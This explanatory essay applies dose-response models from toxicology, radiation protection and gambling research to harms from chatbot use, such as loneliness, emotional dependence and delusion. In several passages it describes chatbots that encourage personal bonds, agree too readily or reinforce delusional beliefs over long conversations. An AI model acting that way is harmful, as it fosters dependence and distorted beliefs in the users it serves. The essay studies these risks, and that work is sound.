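# Dose and Response in Harm from AI Use: Do Longer, More Frequent or Accumulated Interactions Raise the Risk?

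## Doses of AI use and the harms they might cause

A dose-response relationship is the way an effect changes as exposure to its cause grows. Toxicologists study it for poisons and drugs, and researchers on gambling, alcohol and screen time have borrowed the method to work out how much is harmful. People now use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT for company and advice as well as for work, which raises the question of whether using a chatbot for longer, more often or over more months increases the risk of loneliness, dependence, delusion or other harms. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) argue that public-health researchers should study AI use as an exposure, much as they study air pollution, but note that AI use can also benefit people.

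Two people who spend the same amount of time each week with the same chatbot probably face different risks if they spread that time differently. For example, one person might talk to it for an hour every evening, while another talks to it from eleven on Saturday night until six on Sunday morning and then not again until the next weekend. Both use it for seven hours a week. The all-night user has lost a night's sleep and held a conversation seven times as long. The evening user has a daily habit, and may have given up some time with other people to keep it. Which of them is worse off depends on the type of harm and how it comes about.

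### Measures of dose

The dose is the amount of AI interaction a person receives, but it means little unless the measure is specified. Suppose one person uses AI for 60 minutes every evening and another uses it for 420 minutes one night a week. Session length is the number of minutes or messages in one continuous conversation, and it is seven times longer for the second person. Frequency is how often a person uses AI in a given period, and it is seven times higher for the first. Cumulative exposure is total use over weeks, months or years, and it is about 365 hours a year for both. Intensity is how strong the exposure is per minute, for example how warm or emotionally engaging the system is. It could differ between these two people, since one may be practising Spanish verbs and the other confiding in a simulated girlfriend.

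Even measuring session length requires a rule for when a session ends. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on a chatbot platform, counted a new session after 30 minutes of inactivity. Its average estimates held steady when the researchers used gaps of 60 and 90 minutes instead. The rule can matter more for a single person. If the all-night user breaks off for 45 minutes to eat, the 30-minute rule splits one long session into two, while the 60-minute rule still counts it as one.

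Data cleaning can hide very long sessions. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) took four measures from the logs of Ash, a mental-health chatbot: active days, sessions, messages and minutes. It capped each session at 120 minutes, because an app left open and unattended looks like use in the logs. The cap is sensible for that study's purpose, but under it the evening user would keep all 420 weekly minutes and the all-night user only 120. Minutes capped this way cannot be used to study the effect of very long sessions.

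Minutes and messages also measure different things. A person typing may put five questions into one message and get one long answer, while a person speaking would ask them one at a time, so the same content produces very different message counts. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial of text and voice chatbots, therefore measured time per day.

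But typed conversations have no recorded length, so both teams estimated it with a formula given in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). For each message, they counted the time until the next one if it came within a minute, and 15 seconds otherwise. Suppose someone exchanges four messages with gaps of 40 seconds, 50 seconds and five minutes. The formula gives 40 + 50 + 15 + 15 seconds, or two minutes, for an exchange that took at least six and a half. Phang and colleagues checked the formula against the true length of voice recordings and found that it tended to underestimate. They also warn that it can miss time spent composing a long message, so the error may be worse for text.

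Minutes and message counts can track different things even within one kind of conversation. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), 107 people discussed their goals with a chatbot. Those who talked for more minutes felt somewhat more accountable, but their goals were not reliably more specific. Higher message counts were associated with somewhat more specific goals, but not reliably with feeling more accountable. The correlations were weak (0.22 and 0.24) and the analysis was exploratory, but a researcher who had recorded only one measure would have missed one of these associations.

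Many studies have no logs and rely on what people remember, which may be inaccurate. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 52 people described their AI use and then donated their chat records. Only 12 correctly named the role in which they used AI most, and participants tended to under-report asking it subjective personal questions. These errors concern the kind of use rather than the hours, but the kind of use may matter as much for harms such as emotional dependence.

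Intensity is the hardest of the four to define. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers controlled it by adjusting a model's internal activity. This made the model more or less relationship-seeking, meaning that it invited a personal bond, for instance through simulated emotion or self-disclosure. The researchers used five settings, from −1 to +1. In one study participants had a single session of 30 to 40 minutes, and in another they talked to the model daily for four weeks, so the researchers could vary the strength of the exposure separately from its amount.

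Other authors use "intensity" differently. Parikh and colleagues use it to cover the frequency, duration and trajectory of use. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), the intensity score averages the number of chatbots a person talks to, the time spent each day, and how emotionally connected the person feels. Someone who makes small talk for two hours a day can therefore get the same score as someone who talks for ten minutes but feels deeply connected. Such a score is also a problem in studies of emotional dependence, because the measure of dose already includes part of the outcome.

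An hour of chatbot use is a less uniform dose than a milligram of lead, because chatbots adapt to each user and companies change the underlying models, sometimes between one survey and the next. Parikh and colleagues treat this as a basic difficulty for the dose-response approach, because two people with the same recorded use have in effect received different treatments.

### The harms and how researchers score them

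Researchers have not agreed on names for the harms. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of "problematic AI use" and found the label applied to three different things: compulsive use, over-reliance on AI for thinking, and emotional dependence. Some authors treated "dependence" and "addiction" as synonyms, while others insisted that they differ. One study presented as research on reliance was actually about emotional bonding.

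Delusion is covered in a separate, clinical literature. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, describe a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusional convictions or a suicidal crisis. They also list lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, which can do harm even when the chatbot's replies contain nothing overtly unsafe.

| Harm | What it means | How researchers measure it |
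|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Feeling isolated, whatever company a person actually has | Eight-item UCLA Loneliness Scale, rated 1 to 4 |
| Less contact with people | Less time and closeness with family and friends | Six-item Lubben Social Network Scale, rated 0 to 5 |
| Emotional dependence | Needing the AI for emotional support and feeling distress when it is unavailable | "Craving" items from the Affective Dependence Scale, reworded for chatbots, rated 1 to 5 |
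| Problematic use | Compulsive use that continues despite bad consequences | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, or a shorter six-item scale |
| Depressive symptoms | Low mood, loss of interest and related complaints | Short screening questionnaires, sometimes a clinical diagnosis |
| Delusion | A fixed false belief that contrary evidence does not shift | Clinicians' case reports and chat transcripts |
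| Loss of skill | Doing a task worse after coming to rely on AI for it | Performance when the AI is unavailable |

The six-item scale for problematic use averages a respondent's ratings of six statements, each from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often). *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use* quotes a statement about having tried to cut down without success, and *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators* quotes one about an urge to use AI "more and more". Someone who experiences all six problems occasionally (3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2) scores 2.5, and so does someone who very often fails to cut down but very rarely experiences three of the others (5, 5, 2, 1, 1, 1).

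Group averages lose even more information. An average rise of 0.1 points across a hundred people could mean that everyone got worse by 0.1 points, or that five people got worse by two points and the rest didn't change. This loss is serious when the harm may fall on a small minority.

Comparing scores from different studies also requires care. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, describes the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale as 11 items rated 1 to 4, with totals from 11 to 55, but the maximum total with those ratings is 44. Fang and colleagues describe ratings from 1 to 5 for the same scale, which would give a maximum of 55. Neither of the main psychiatric manuals recognises a disorder of chatbot use, so there is no official diagnosis against which to check a cut-off score. Vasiliu also distinguishes frequent use that benefits a person from use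 they can't control. A programmer, for example, may use an AI system for eight hours a day without wanting or needing to cut down.

Different harms probably depend on different measures of dose. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) sorts harms by time: some can come from a single reply, some need many turns of conversation, and some appear only after prolonged exposure. Morrin and colleagues argue that the risk of delusion often builds up across extended dialogue, without a single tipping point. If it builds within one sitting, someone who talks to an AI all night is at greater risk than someone who talks to it for a while every evening. The reverse may be true if it builds across weeks, with each conversation picking up where the last one stopped. Loss of skill seems more likely to come from regularly delegating tasks to AI than from one long night of use.

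### Shapes of the curve

A dose-response curve plots the size or probability of a harm against the dose. The simplest shape, the linear no-threshold model, is a straight line rising from zero. Each extra hour a week adds the same risk, so no dose stands out as a place to set a limit. In a threshold model, the line stays flat up to a certain dose and then rises. A cap just below that dose would prevent the harm without restricting light users.

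If the dose-response curve has a plateau, harm rises at low doses and then levels off. Cutting down from six hours a day to five would achieve very little, and most of the benefit would come from changes at the low end of use.

In a J-shaped curve, harm dips before it rises, so people who use none fare slightly worse than people who use a little, and heavy users fare worst. Parikh and colleagues think a curve like this is possible for AI, with benefits at moderate levels of use and harms at the extremes. If so, advice to abstain would leave some people worse off. In an inverted U, harm rises and then falls, so moderate users fare worst. This may happen because people who felt themselves getting worse may have quit, and so are missing from the heaviest users. Readers also need to know what the vertical axis measures, because the same finding will dip and then rise on a graph of loneliness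 but rise and then dip on a graph of well-being.

The choice of dose measure for the horizontal axis matters just as much. The two seven-hour users have the same dose on a graph of weekly minutes but very different doses on a graph of longest session. If long sessions cause the harm, the weekly graph will show two people with equal doses and different outcomes, and a researcher may well attribute the difference to personality. The scale of the axis also changes the shape of the curve. The researchers who studied Ash took logarithms of minutes, a common way to keep a few very heavy users from dominating an analysis. On that scale, the step from one hour to two is about as wide as the step from ten to twenty, so a straight rising line means that harm increases quickly at first and then more and more slowly as hours are added.

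### What a trial can show that a survey cannot

Suppose a survey finds that people who use chatbots for two hours a day are lonelier than people who use them for ten minutes. The chatbot may have made them lonely. Or they may have turned to it because they were already lonely, which is called reverse causation. Or something else may have caused both the loneliness and the heavy use, which is called confounding. For example, a man whose wife has died may be lonely and awake at night talking to a chatbot, and he might be just as lonely without it. These explanations can all be true at once. Fang and colleagues point to earlier research in which loneliness was both a cause and an effect of problematic internet use, and chatbots could easily produce the same loop.

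A better survey can narrow the possible explanations. Parikh and colleagues outline one that would follow teenagers aged 13 to 17 with no previous diagnosis of depression for 12 months, track their chatbot use through questionnaires and app logs, and record who becomes depressed. The analysis would adjust for earlier mental health, social and economic background, social media use and peer relationships. Starting with undiagnosed teenagers makes it less likely that depression led to the chatbot use, but Parikh and colleagues recognise that a teenager who is becoming depressed may seek out a chatbot long before seeing a doctor. The analysis also couldn't adjust for factors the study didn't measure.

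A randomised trial deals with this by assigning exposures at random. With enough participants, people who are bereaved, shy or sleeping badly end up spread about evenly across the groups, as do traits that nobody recorded. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would explain, the exposure is the likely cause. The comparison group also guards against regression to the mean, the tendency of people who score as very lonely one month to score closer to average the next, with or without a chatbot. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute that change to the chatbot.

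A randomised trial can reliably show the effects only of what it randomises. In the trial that Fang and colleagues and Phang and colleagues both describe, the researchers randomised the medium (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and the type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days and let them continue for as long as they liked. Random assignment makes the voice and text groups comparable at the start, but comparing people who chose to talk for 25 minutes a day with people who stopped at five has the weaknesses of a survey, because lonelier people may have chosen to talk for longer. To test whether seven hours in one night is worse than an hour a day, an experimenter would have to fix the weekly total and randomly assign the schedule, and an ethics board would probably not approve making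 one group stay up until six in the morning.

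## Threshold, linear and cumulative models from toxicology

Toxicologists often have to compare schedules of exposure, because one worker may breathe a little solvent all week and another a lot in one afternoon. Their formulas are simple enough to apply to chatbot use, but whether the evening user or the all-night user is worse off depends on which formula is used. All figures for AI use in the worked examples are illustrative and are not estimates of real risk.

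### Linear and threshold formulas

Let D be the dose, measured here in hours of chatbot use per week, and let R₀ be the risk for someone who uses none. In the linear no-threshold model, the risk at dose D is

R(D) = R₀ + bD

where b is the extra risk from each weekly hour. In the threshold model, harm begins only above a dose T:

R(D) = R₀ if D ≤ T

R(D) = R₀ + b(D − T) if D > T

Suppose 5% of non-users become seriously lonely in a year, b is one percentage point, and T is seven hours a week. Someone who uses a chatbot for 14 hours a week has a risk of 19% under the linear model and 12% under the threshold model. At six hours a week, the risks are 11% and 5%. The models also have different implications for who should cut down. Under the linear model, a thousand people who each give up one weekly hour prevent ten cases, and so do a hundred people who each give up ten. Under the threshold model,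 the thousand people prevent no cases if they were already using chatbots for less than seven hours a week.

Regulators choose between the models largely according to how they think the damage happens. Radiation can start a cancer by damaging the DNA of a single cell, so even a small dose might be enough. A larger dose makes the cancer more likely but no more severe. Radiation burns appear only after many cells have died, and experiments can find a threshold dose below which they do not occur. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore uses a linear model for cancer and sets its limits for tissue damage at a margin below the threshold. The linear model was partly a policy choice. When the agency last overhauled its rules, in 1991, it acknowledged that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer, and it assumed as a precaution that they do.

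Regulators of chemicals have traditionally made the same distinction, according to *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report* (White, Cote and colleagues, 2008). Without good evidence about a particular substance, they assume a linear curve for carcinogens and a threshold for everything else. To set a limit for a non-carcinogen, they can take the highest dose that caused no observed harm and divide it by uncertainty factors, such as 10 for the possibility that people are more sensitive than laboratory animals. The method would be awkward for chatbots. If a trial found no harm at 60 minutes a day, and a regulator divided by 10 in case some users were more sensitive than the participants, the limit would be six minutes a day.

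Asking how each harm comes about is still useful. Lost sleep probably has a threshold, since half an hour with a chatbot at lunchtime doesn't make anyone sleep less. Lost contact with friends might not, if every hour with the chatbot replaces a few minutes with them.

### The dispute over low doses

The two models differ most at low doses, where evidence is hardest to get. About 20% of Americans would die of solid cancers regardless of radiation exposure, and the NRC points out that a few extra deaths from very low doses can't be detected against that background. Among atomic bomb survivors, cancer risk is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligrays of absorbed radiation. Below that, chance variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect.

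Loneliness is common too, so studies of light chatbot use face the same problem. Suppose 20% of non-users are lonely and light use raises the figure to 21%. A trial would need about 25,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If heavy use raised the figure to 30%, about 290 people per group would be enough. A trial of ordinary size that finds no harm from ten minutes a day can't show whether that amount is below a threshold or raises the risk slightly, as a linear model predicts.

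According to *The scientific nature of the linear no-threshold (LNT) model*, some researchers think the linear model underestimates the risk of low doses of radiation, because damaged cells may affect their neighbours, while others think that the body's repair processes remove the risk or even produce a benefit. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider the model. The NRC's proposed rule of July 2026 keeps a linear model, because the agency found no alternative that had scientific consensus and was ready for use in regulation. But the proposal drops the requirement to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", on the grounds that operators were pursuing tiny reductions at great expense. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) condemns the change,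 while the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Comment NRC ALARA review process* asks for a fresh review of the linear model.

The proposal distinguishes the claim that a small dose carries some risk from the claim that someone should act on that risk. Even if the risk from chatbot use rose in a straight line from zero, the slope could be so shallow that advising light users would not be worth the effort.

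Hormesis is a beneficial effect at low doses of something that is harmful at high doses. Cook and Calabrese (2006), in *The Importance of Hormesis to Public Health*, consider it more common than the linear curves that regulators use, and argue that risk assessment should account for it. Thayer, Melnick and colleagues (2005), in *Fundamental Flaws of Hormesis for Public Health Decisions*, object that researchers often apply the label to any curve that changes direction, without showing what causes the change. Polluters would also benefit from a finding that low doses of pollution are healthy, and *The Hormesis Concept* reports that polluting industries have funded some of the most prolific researchers in the field. In 2021, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied three petitions to abandon the linear model, saying it saw no compelling evidence that hormesis was a valid basis for radiation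 rules.

Chatbots could show a J-shaped curve however the argument over hormesis is settled, because a short conversation might comfort a lonely person directly, without the body or mind having to adapt to a mild poison. But one objection to hormesis also applies to chatbots. *Hormesis and Its Place in Nonmonotonic Dose–Response Relationships* concludes that a low-dose benefit for a single outcome is unlikely to be of much use when a substance has several toxic effects. Twenty minutes a day with a companion chatbot might ease loneliness while also starting a dependence, and a graph of loneliness alone would show only the benefit.

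### Individual thresholds inside a smooth curve

The threshold formula gives everyone the same T, but people probably differ. Suppose that each person has a sharp personal threshold, measured in hours of chatbot use per day. Suppose also that these thresholds are lognormal (a bell curve once the hours are on a logarithmic scale), with a median of 4 hours and a geometric standard deviation of 2, so that about two thirds of people have thresholds between 2 and 8 hours. If everyone used a chatbot for D hours a day, the share harmed would be

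P(D) = Φ(ln(D/4) / ln 2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from the mean. At one hour a day, z is −2 and the share is about 2%.

| Hours a day | Share harmed | Apparent share harmed if people misreport their hours | Straight line from zero through the 4-hour point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 8% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 16% | 24% | 25% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
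| 8 | 84% | 76% | 100% |

*All figures are illustrative. The misreporting column assumes that true use scatters around reported use with a geometric standard deviation of 2.*

The share of people harmed rises smoothly with dose, even though every person in the example has a sharp threshold. A researcher who found this curve in a survey might wrongly conclude that thresholds don't exist. A regulator who set the safe limit at the median threshold, four hours a day, would make a worse mistake, because half of the people who used a chatbot for that long would be harmed.

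White and colleagues think large studies of ozone, lead and second-hand smoke have found no evident threshold in the population partly because individual thresholds vary. Almost all the experts at their workshop preferred a straight line as the default for populations, even if individuals have thresholds. Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues (2011) reply, in *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception*, that variation broadens the curve without straightening it. Differences in sensitivity multiply, so someone who absorbs three times as much of a chemical, and whose metabolism makes each unit five times as harmful, is 15 times as sensitive. Multiplying many such factors tends to give a lognormal distribution, which is very flat near zero. In the illustrative example, half an hour a day harms about 0.1% of people, compared with about 6% on the straight line.

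Rhomberg and colleagues attribute the straight lines in real studies to errors in measuring exposure. If some people who report using a chatbot for one hour a day actually use it for three, their injuries are plotted at one hour. Such errors flatten the illustrative curve, making it look much more like the straight line up to four hours a day. This is a serious problem for research on AI use, which often relies on memory.

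White and colleagues also argue that a chemical adds to whatever is already making people ill, so if some people are always on the verge of an illness, even a tiny dose will make a few of them ill. Rhomberg and colleagues answer that living systems resist small disturbances, and that the sick are a distinct group rather than the far end of a continuum. They add that if many people were on the verge, a single brief exposure would sometimes cause diseases that in practice take prolonged exposure. This objection seems weaker for loneliness than for poisoning, because loneliness scores vary continuously and any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. It may be stronger for delusion, if most people can read a strange or flattering AI reply and soon forget it.

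### Haber's rule and the "concentration" of a conversation

So far the dose has been a number of hours, as if every hour were equally strong. Fritz Haber, a German chemist who studied poison gas, proposed a way to combine strength and time. If C is the concentration of a gas in the air and t is how long someone breathes it, then Haber's rule is

C × t = k

where k is a constant for a given effect. Halve the concentration, and the same effect takes twice as long.

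Haber's rule often fails. The National Research Council's *Standing Operating Procedures for Developing Acute Exposure Guideline Levels for Hazardous Chemicals* (2001) gives data on dogs that breathed dimethylhydrazine, a toxic vapour. A concentration of 22,300 parts per million killed half of them in five minutes, while 981 parts per million killed half in an hour. Under the rule, concentration multiplied by time would be the same in both cases, but it was 111,500 ppm-minutes for the five-minute exposure and 58,860 for the hour-long one. When the exposure was spread over an hour, about half the total dose was enough to kill half the dogs.

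In *Concentration-time mortality response relationship of irritant and systemically acting vapours and gases* (1986), ten Berge and colleagues reanalysed older experiments and found that a more general formula often fits very well:

Cⁿ × t = k

The exponent n depends on the chemical and the effect, and ranged from 0.8 to 3.5 across about 20 chemicals. When n is 1, the formula is Haber's rule. When n is 3.5, the same effect takes about 11 times as long at half the concentration, so brief strong exposures are much worse than long weak ones. When n is below 1, duration matters more than concentration, as it did for the dogs.

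Some toxicologists put the exponent on time instead. *Time-Cumulative Toxicity of Neonicotinoids*, a paper on a class of insecticides, describes carcinogens whose effect grew with C × t², so doubling the exposure time had the same effect as quadrupling the concentration. The paper attributes such effects to chemicals that bind irreversibly to their targets, so later exposure adds to the damage remaining from earlier exposure.

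In a conversation, the natural counterpart of concentration is intensity, and the closest measurements of it come from experiments that adjusted how relationship-seeking a model was. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* treats the strength of the adjustment as a dose, citing the sixteenth-century physician Paracelsus, who wrote that the dose makes the poison. The response was often nonlinear, and for some outcomes it was an inverted U. Haber's rule, however, needs a scale on which zero means none and 2 means twice as much as 1. Zero on the steering scale meant an unadjusted model, which may already be quite warm, so C × t would be zero for a conversation of any length with an ordinary chatbot.

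With a better scale, an experimenter could estimate n by finding pairs of exposures that have the same effect. If 20 minutes with a model that was twice as warm had the same effect as 60 minutes with the ordinary one, then 2ⁿ = 3, and n would be about 1.6. Each harm would need its own estimate, because the relevant concentration might be warmth for emotional dependence but readiness to agree for delusion.

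For some harms, concentration may hardly matter. The steering researchers suggest that heavy use may harm people by displacing healthier activities. An hour of language practice with a chatbot takes as much time from friends as an hour with a simulated romantic partner. If so, n in the formula would be 0 and only t would count. Intensity could still matter indirectly, if a warmer chatbot kept people talking for longer.

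### Accumulation and recovery

Haber's rule gives the same answer for seven hours in one night and an hour on each of seven evenings, as long as the intensity is the same. It makes no allowance for recovery in between. A simple way to add it is to imagine a load that rises by one unit with each minute of use and halves every day:

load after today's session = today's minutes + ½ × yesterday's load

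The evening user adds 60 minutes each day. The peak load settles at 120, because 120 halves to 60 by the next day and the new session adds 60 again. The all-night user adds 420 minutes once a week. By the following week the load has halved seven times and 1/128 remains, so the peak settles at 420 × 128/127, or about 423. These figures and the one-day half-life are illustrative.

| Days since the long session | All-night user's load | Evening user's load |
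|---|---|---|
| 0 | 423 | 120 |
| 1 | 212 | 120 |
| 2 | 106 | 120 |
| 3 | 53 | 120 |
| 4 | 26 | 120 |
| 5 | 13 | 120 |
| 6 | 7 | 120 |
| Average | 120 | 120 |

If harm is proportional to the load each day, the two users suffer equal total harm. If harm begins above a threshold anywhere between 120 and 423, only the all-night user suffers it. At a threshold of 200, for example, that user exceeds it on two days a week. At a threshold of 100, the all-night user exceeds it on three days a week and the evening user on all seven, so spreading the hours out isn't always safer under a threshold model.

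The calculation adds each session's load all at once. If the load also decayed during the session, the peaks would be about 118 for the evening user and 383 for the all-night user, which is a small change. Changing the half-life has a much larger effect. The peaks would be about 636 and 840 if the load took a week to halve, and about 2,450 and 2,640 if it took four weeks. When recovery is that slow, the schedule hardly affects the peak, so a researcher needs to know little more than the cumulative exposure.

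White and colleagues propose sorting chemicals by whether their damage is reversible, how quickly the body repairs it, and how many unrepaired steps it takes to produce an illness. Researchers could try sorting harms from AI use the same way. People usually recover from one lost night of sleep within days, so session length and the gaps between sessions should matter for harms caused by lost sleep. A neglected friendship may take months to repair, if it recovers at all, so total use over those months would be the better measure. These are guesses, and researchers can't check them with blood tests, as toxicologists do to find a drug's half-life.

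Workplace rules for chemicals cover both average and peak exposure. *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction*, from ACGIH, an American association of industrial hygienists, describes a limit on average exposure over an eight-hour day and, for some substances, a separate limit on exposure in any 15-minute period. A worker can exceed the 15-minute limit while staying within the eight-hour one. Similarly, a person who uses AI all night can have a high peak in use even if their average use is moderate.

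### A dose gradient as evidence of cause

Epidemiologists also use the dose-response curve as evidence that an exposure causes harm. In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine viewpoints for judging whether an association is causal. One was the "biological gradient", the idea that a causal explanation becomes more likely if more exposure goes with more disease. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, compared Hill's list with three modern approaches to causal reasoning and found enough overlap to consider the list still important.

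A dose-response gradient in chatbot use is weak evidence of harm, because reverse causation can produce one. If mildly lonely people use chatbots for 30 minutes a day, moderately lonely people for an hour and very lonely people for two, a survey will show loneliness rising with use even if chatbots have no effect on it. Reverse causation is much less of a concern with lead in drinking water, since illness doesn't usually make people switch to a more contaminated supply.

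The lack of a gradient proves little either, because harm might begin at a dose above any the participants used, or level off below the lightest use in the study. Hill recommended the criterion only where it made sense, and *Evaluating treatments in health care* argues that it often doesn't in psychiatry, where the best dose of a drug isn't necessarily the highest one tested. EFSA's *Draft for internal testing Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence*, written for European food-safety assessments, treats Hill's viewpoints as guidelines for weighing all the evidence together, not as a checklist that proves causation. A gradient is much stronger evidence when experimenters assign the doses at random, as the steering researchers did with intensity.

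### Where the analogy breaks down

Haber's rule multiplies a fixed concentration by time, so it relies on a solvent not changing in response to the person who breathes it. A chatbot's behaviour can shift as a conversation grows. Suppose the intensity of that behaviour is 1 in the first hour of a session, rises by 1 in each further hour, and resets when a new session starts. Seven one-hour sessions add up to 7, but one seven-hour session adds up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7, or 28. Someone who used the chatbot all night would receive four times the exposure of someone who spread the same hours over seven evenings, even without accounting for recovery between sessions. If the chatbot carried its behaviour over between sessions, through a memory feature for example, the evening user would lose this advantage.

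People also benefit from using AI, whereas nobody benefits from lead in the water. This difference doesn't weaken the analogy much, because radiation protection already includes a principle of justification, under which an exposure should do more good than harm, and doctors accept the side effects of a drug that works. Even if every hour of use adds risk, as in a linear no-threshold model, the best number of hours isn't necessarily zero. It could be well above zero if the first half hour a day is very useful and the fourth hour is nearly worthless. The best number would also differ between the programmer and the person confiding in a companion.

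The most serious difficulty is that users choose their own dose, and the effects of one day's use can influence how much they choose the next day. Suppose someone would use a chatbot for one hour a day if it had no effect on them, but each hour causes enough distress to add f hours to the next day's use:

tomorrow's hours = 1 + f × today's hours

With f at 0.5, use settles at two hours a day. With f at 0.8 it settles at five, and if f reaches 1 it never settles. A moderate difference in sensitivity therefore produces a large difference in dose, so heavy use is partly a result of the harm as well as a cause. The loop also makes cutting down more effective than the linear formula predicts. With f at 0.8, skipping one hour today removes 0.8 hours tomorrow, 0.64 the day after and so on, for a total of five hours including today's. A factory worker whose exposure depends on the ventilation has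 no such loop. Drinkers and gamblers are a closer comparison, since they also decide how much to drink or gamble and may want more when they feel worse.

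## Risk curves in gambling, alcohol and screen-time research

Researchers have drawn dose-response curves for both drinking and gambling. The gambling curves are more instructive because two groups analysed the same Canadian data and disagreed about the shape. Gambling researchers measure gambling by money lost or by days or minutes spent gambling, and usually measure harm with a questionnaire about consequences such as debt, guilt and arguments at home.

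Gambling researchers call a risk curve "J-shaped" if it stays low and fairly flat and then climbs steeply, without the dip at low doses seen in alcohol's J-shaped curve. In their systematic review *Gambling consumption and harm*, Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow (2023) call the gambling curve "exponential" to avoid confusion.

### The dispute over the gambling curve

Currie, Hodgins and colleagues (2006), in *Risk of Harm among Gamblers in the General Population*, used a 2002 health survey of 19,012 Canadians to plot the share of people reporting harm against how often they gambled and how much they spent. They described the curves as J-shaped. They concluded that people could keep their risk low by gambling no more than two or three times a month, and spending no more than $501–1,000 a year and no more than 1% of family income. The odds of harm were about two to eight times higher for people who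 exceeded these limits.

Markham, Young and Doran, in *The relationship between player losses and gambling-related harm*, traced the J-shaped curve to a plotting error. The survey had recorded spending in bands that, as the team explained in The Conversation, grew from $50 to $500 wide, but the graph spaced them equally.

An invented data set shows what this does. Suppose 5,000 people gamble, with 1,000 in each band.

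| Yearly loss | Share harmed | Rise from the band before | Midpoint of band | Rise per extra $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0–50 | 2.5% | – | $25 | – |
| $50–100 | 3.5% | 1 point | $75 | 2 points |
| $100–200 | 5% | 1.5 points | $150 | 2 points |
| $200–500 | 9% | 4 points | $350 | 2 points |
| $500–1,000 | 17% | 8 points | $750 | 2 points |

The line climbs by 1, 1.5, 4 and then 8 points from one band to the next, which looks like a J when the bands are equally spaced but forms a straight line when each band is plotted at its midpoint.

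Markham and colleagues redrew the Canadian graph with midpoints, and the curve came out roughly straight. They also dropped the top band, because it had no upper limit and so no midpoint. If the invented survey had a sixth band, "over $1,000", in which 30% of people were harmed, the line would stay straight with that band plotted at $1,400, bend upwards at $1,200, and almost flatten at $5,000. Leaving the band out avoids guessing where to plot it, but also discards the heaviest gamblers, who matter most for detecting a J-shaped curve. Surveys that record chatbot use in bands, with "over two hours a day" at the top, have the same two problems.

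For their own analysis, Markham and colleagues used surveys from Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway that had recorded exact sums, covering 8,884 people who had completed a problem-gambling questionnaire. They predicted each person's score from the amount lost and the square of that amount. A positive squared term means the curve bends upwards like a J, and a negative one means it rises quickly and then flattens, which they call r-shaped. The curve for total losses was r-shaped in Australia, Canada and Finland and linear in Norway. In Australia, losing $100 a month rather than nothing was associated with a score 0.46 points higher, while losing $1,100 rather than $1,000 was associated with a score only 0.31 points higher.

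This is better evidence than the mis-scaled graph, but it is weak at the low end, where the disagreement matters most. A curve with one squared term can bend in only one direction, so it can't show risk that stays flat for the first $30, climbs and then levels off. The team also drew more flexible curves and saw no flat stretch, although smoothing could hide a short one. The Australian interviewers gave the questionnaire only to people who gambled at least weekly or had lost AU$4,000 in a year, so their survey can show very little about light gamblers. All four surveys relied on what people remembered losing. Errors in those memories can make a curve with a threshold look straighter, as toxicologists have argued about measurement errors in chemical research.

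Greenwood, Youssef and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test of the plotting error in *The shape of gambling risk-curves for frequency, expenditure and proportion of income*. They drew the curves for the same 2,873 gamblers in Tasmania with the bands spaced equally and then with each band at its midpoint. A J appeared with equal spacing but not with midpoints or exact amounts.

Company records measure gambling without relying on gamblers' memories. *In search of lower risk gambling levels using behavioral data* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2022) used the previous three months of records for 35,753 customers of Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company, who had taken an online test of gambling harm. In most of the graphs, harm stayed fairly level up to a certain amount of gambling and then rose steadily.

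The axes of those graphs can also mislead, because each of the 20 points stands for an equal number of customers. About 58% of customers gambled for an hour a month or less, so more than half the points on the graph of time fall within the first hour. Jonsson and colleagues also report risks for bands of mostly equal width. In these bands, the risk still stays flat at low amounts of money wagered. Customers who wagered €70–120 a month were no more likely to report two or more harms than those who wagered under €20, but the risk was 40% higher at €120–170, 95% higher at €170–220 and 155% higher at €220–270. For time, the risk was already 55% higher among customers who gambled for one to two hours a month than among those who gambled for an hour or less, and 200% higher among those who gambled for two to three hours.

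Some of the flatness may come from gambling that the company couldn't see. A customer who wagers €10 with Norsk Tipping and €1,000 on a foreign website appears in the records as a light gambler with serious problems. This would raise the low end of the curve, making the first part look flatter than it is. About 10% of even the lightest gamblers typically reported harm, which Jonsson and colleagues attribute partly to play elsewhere.

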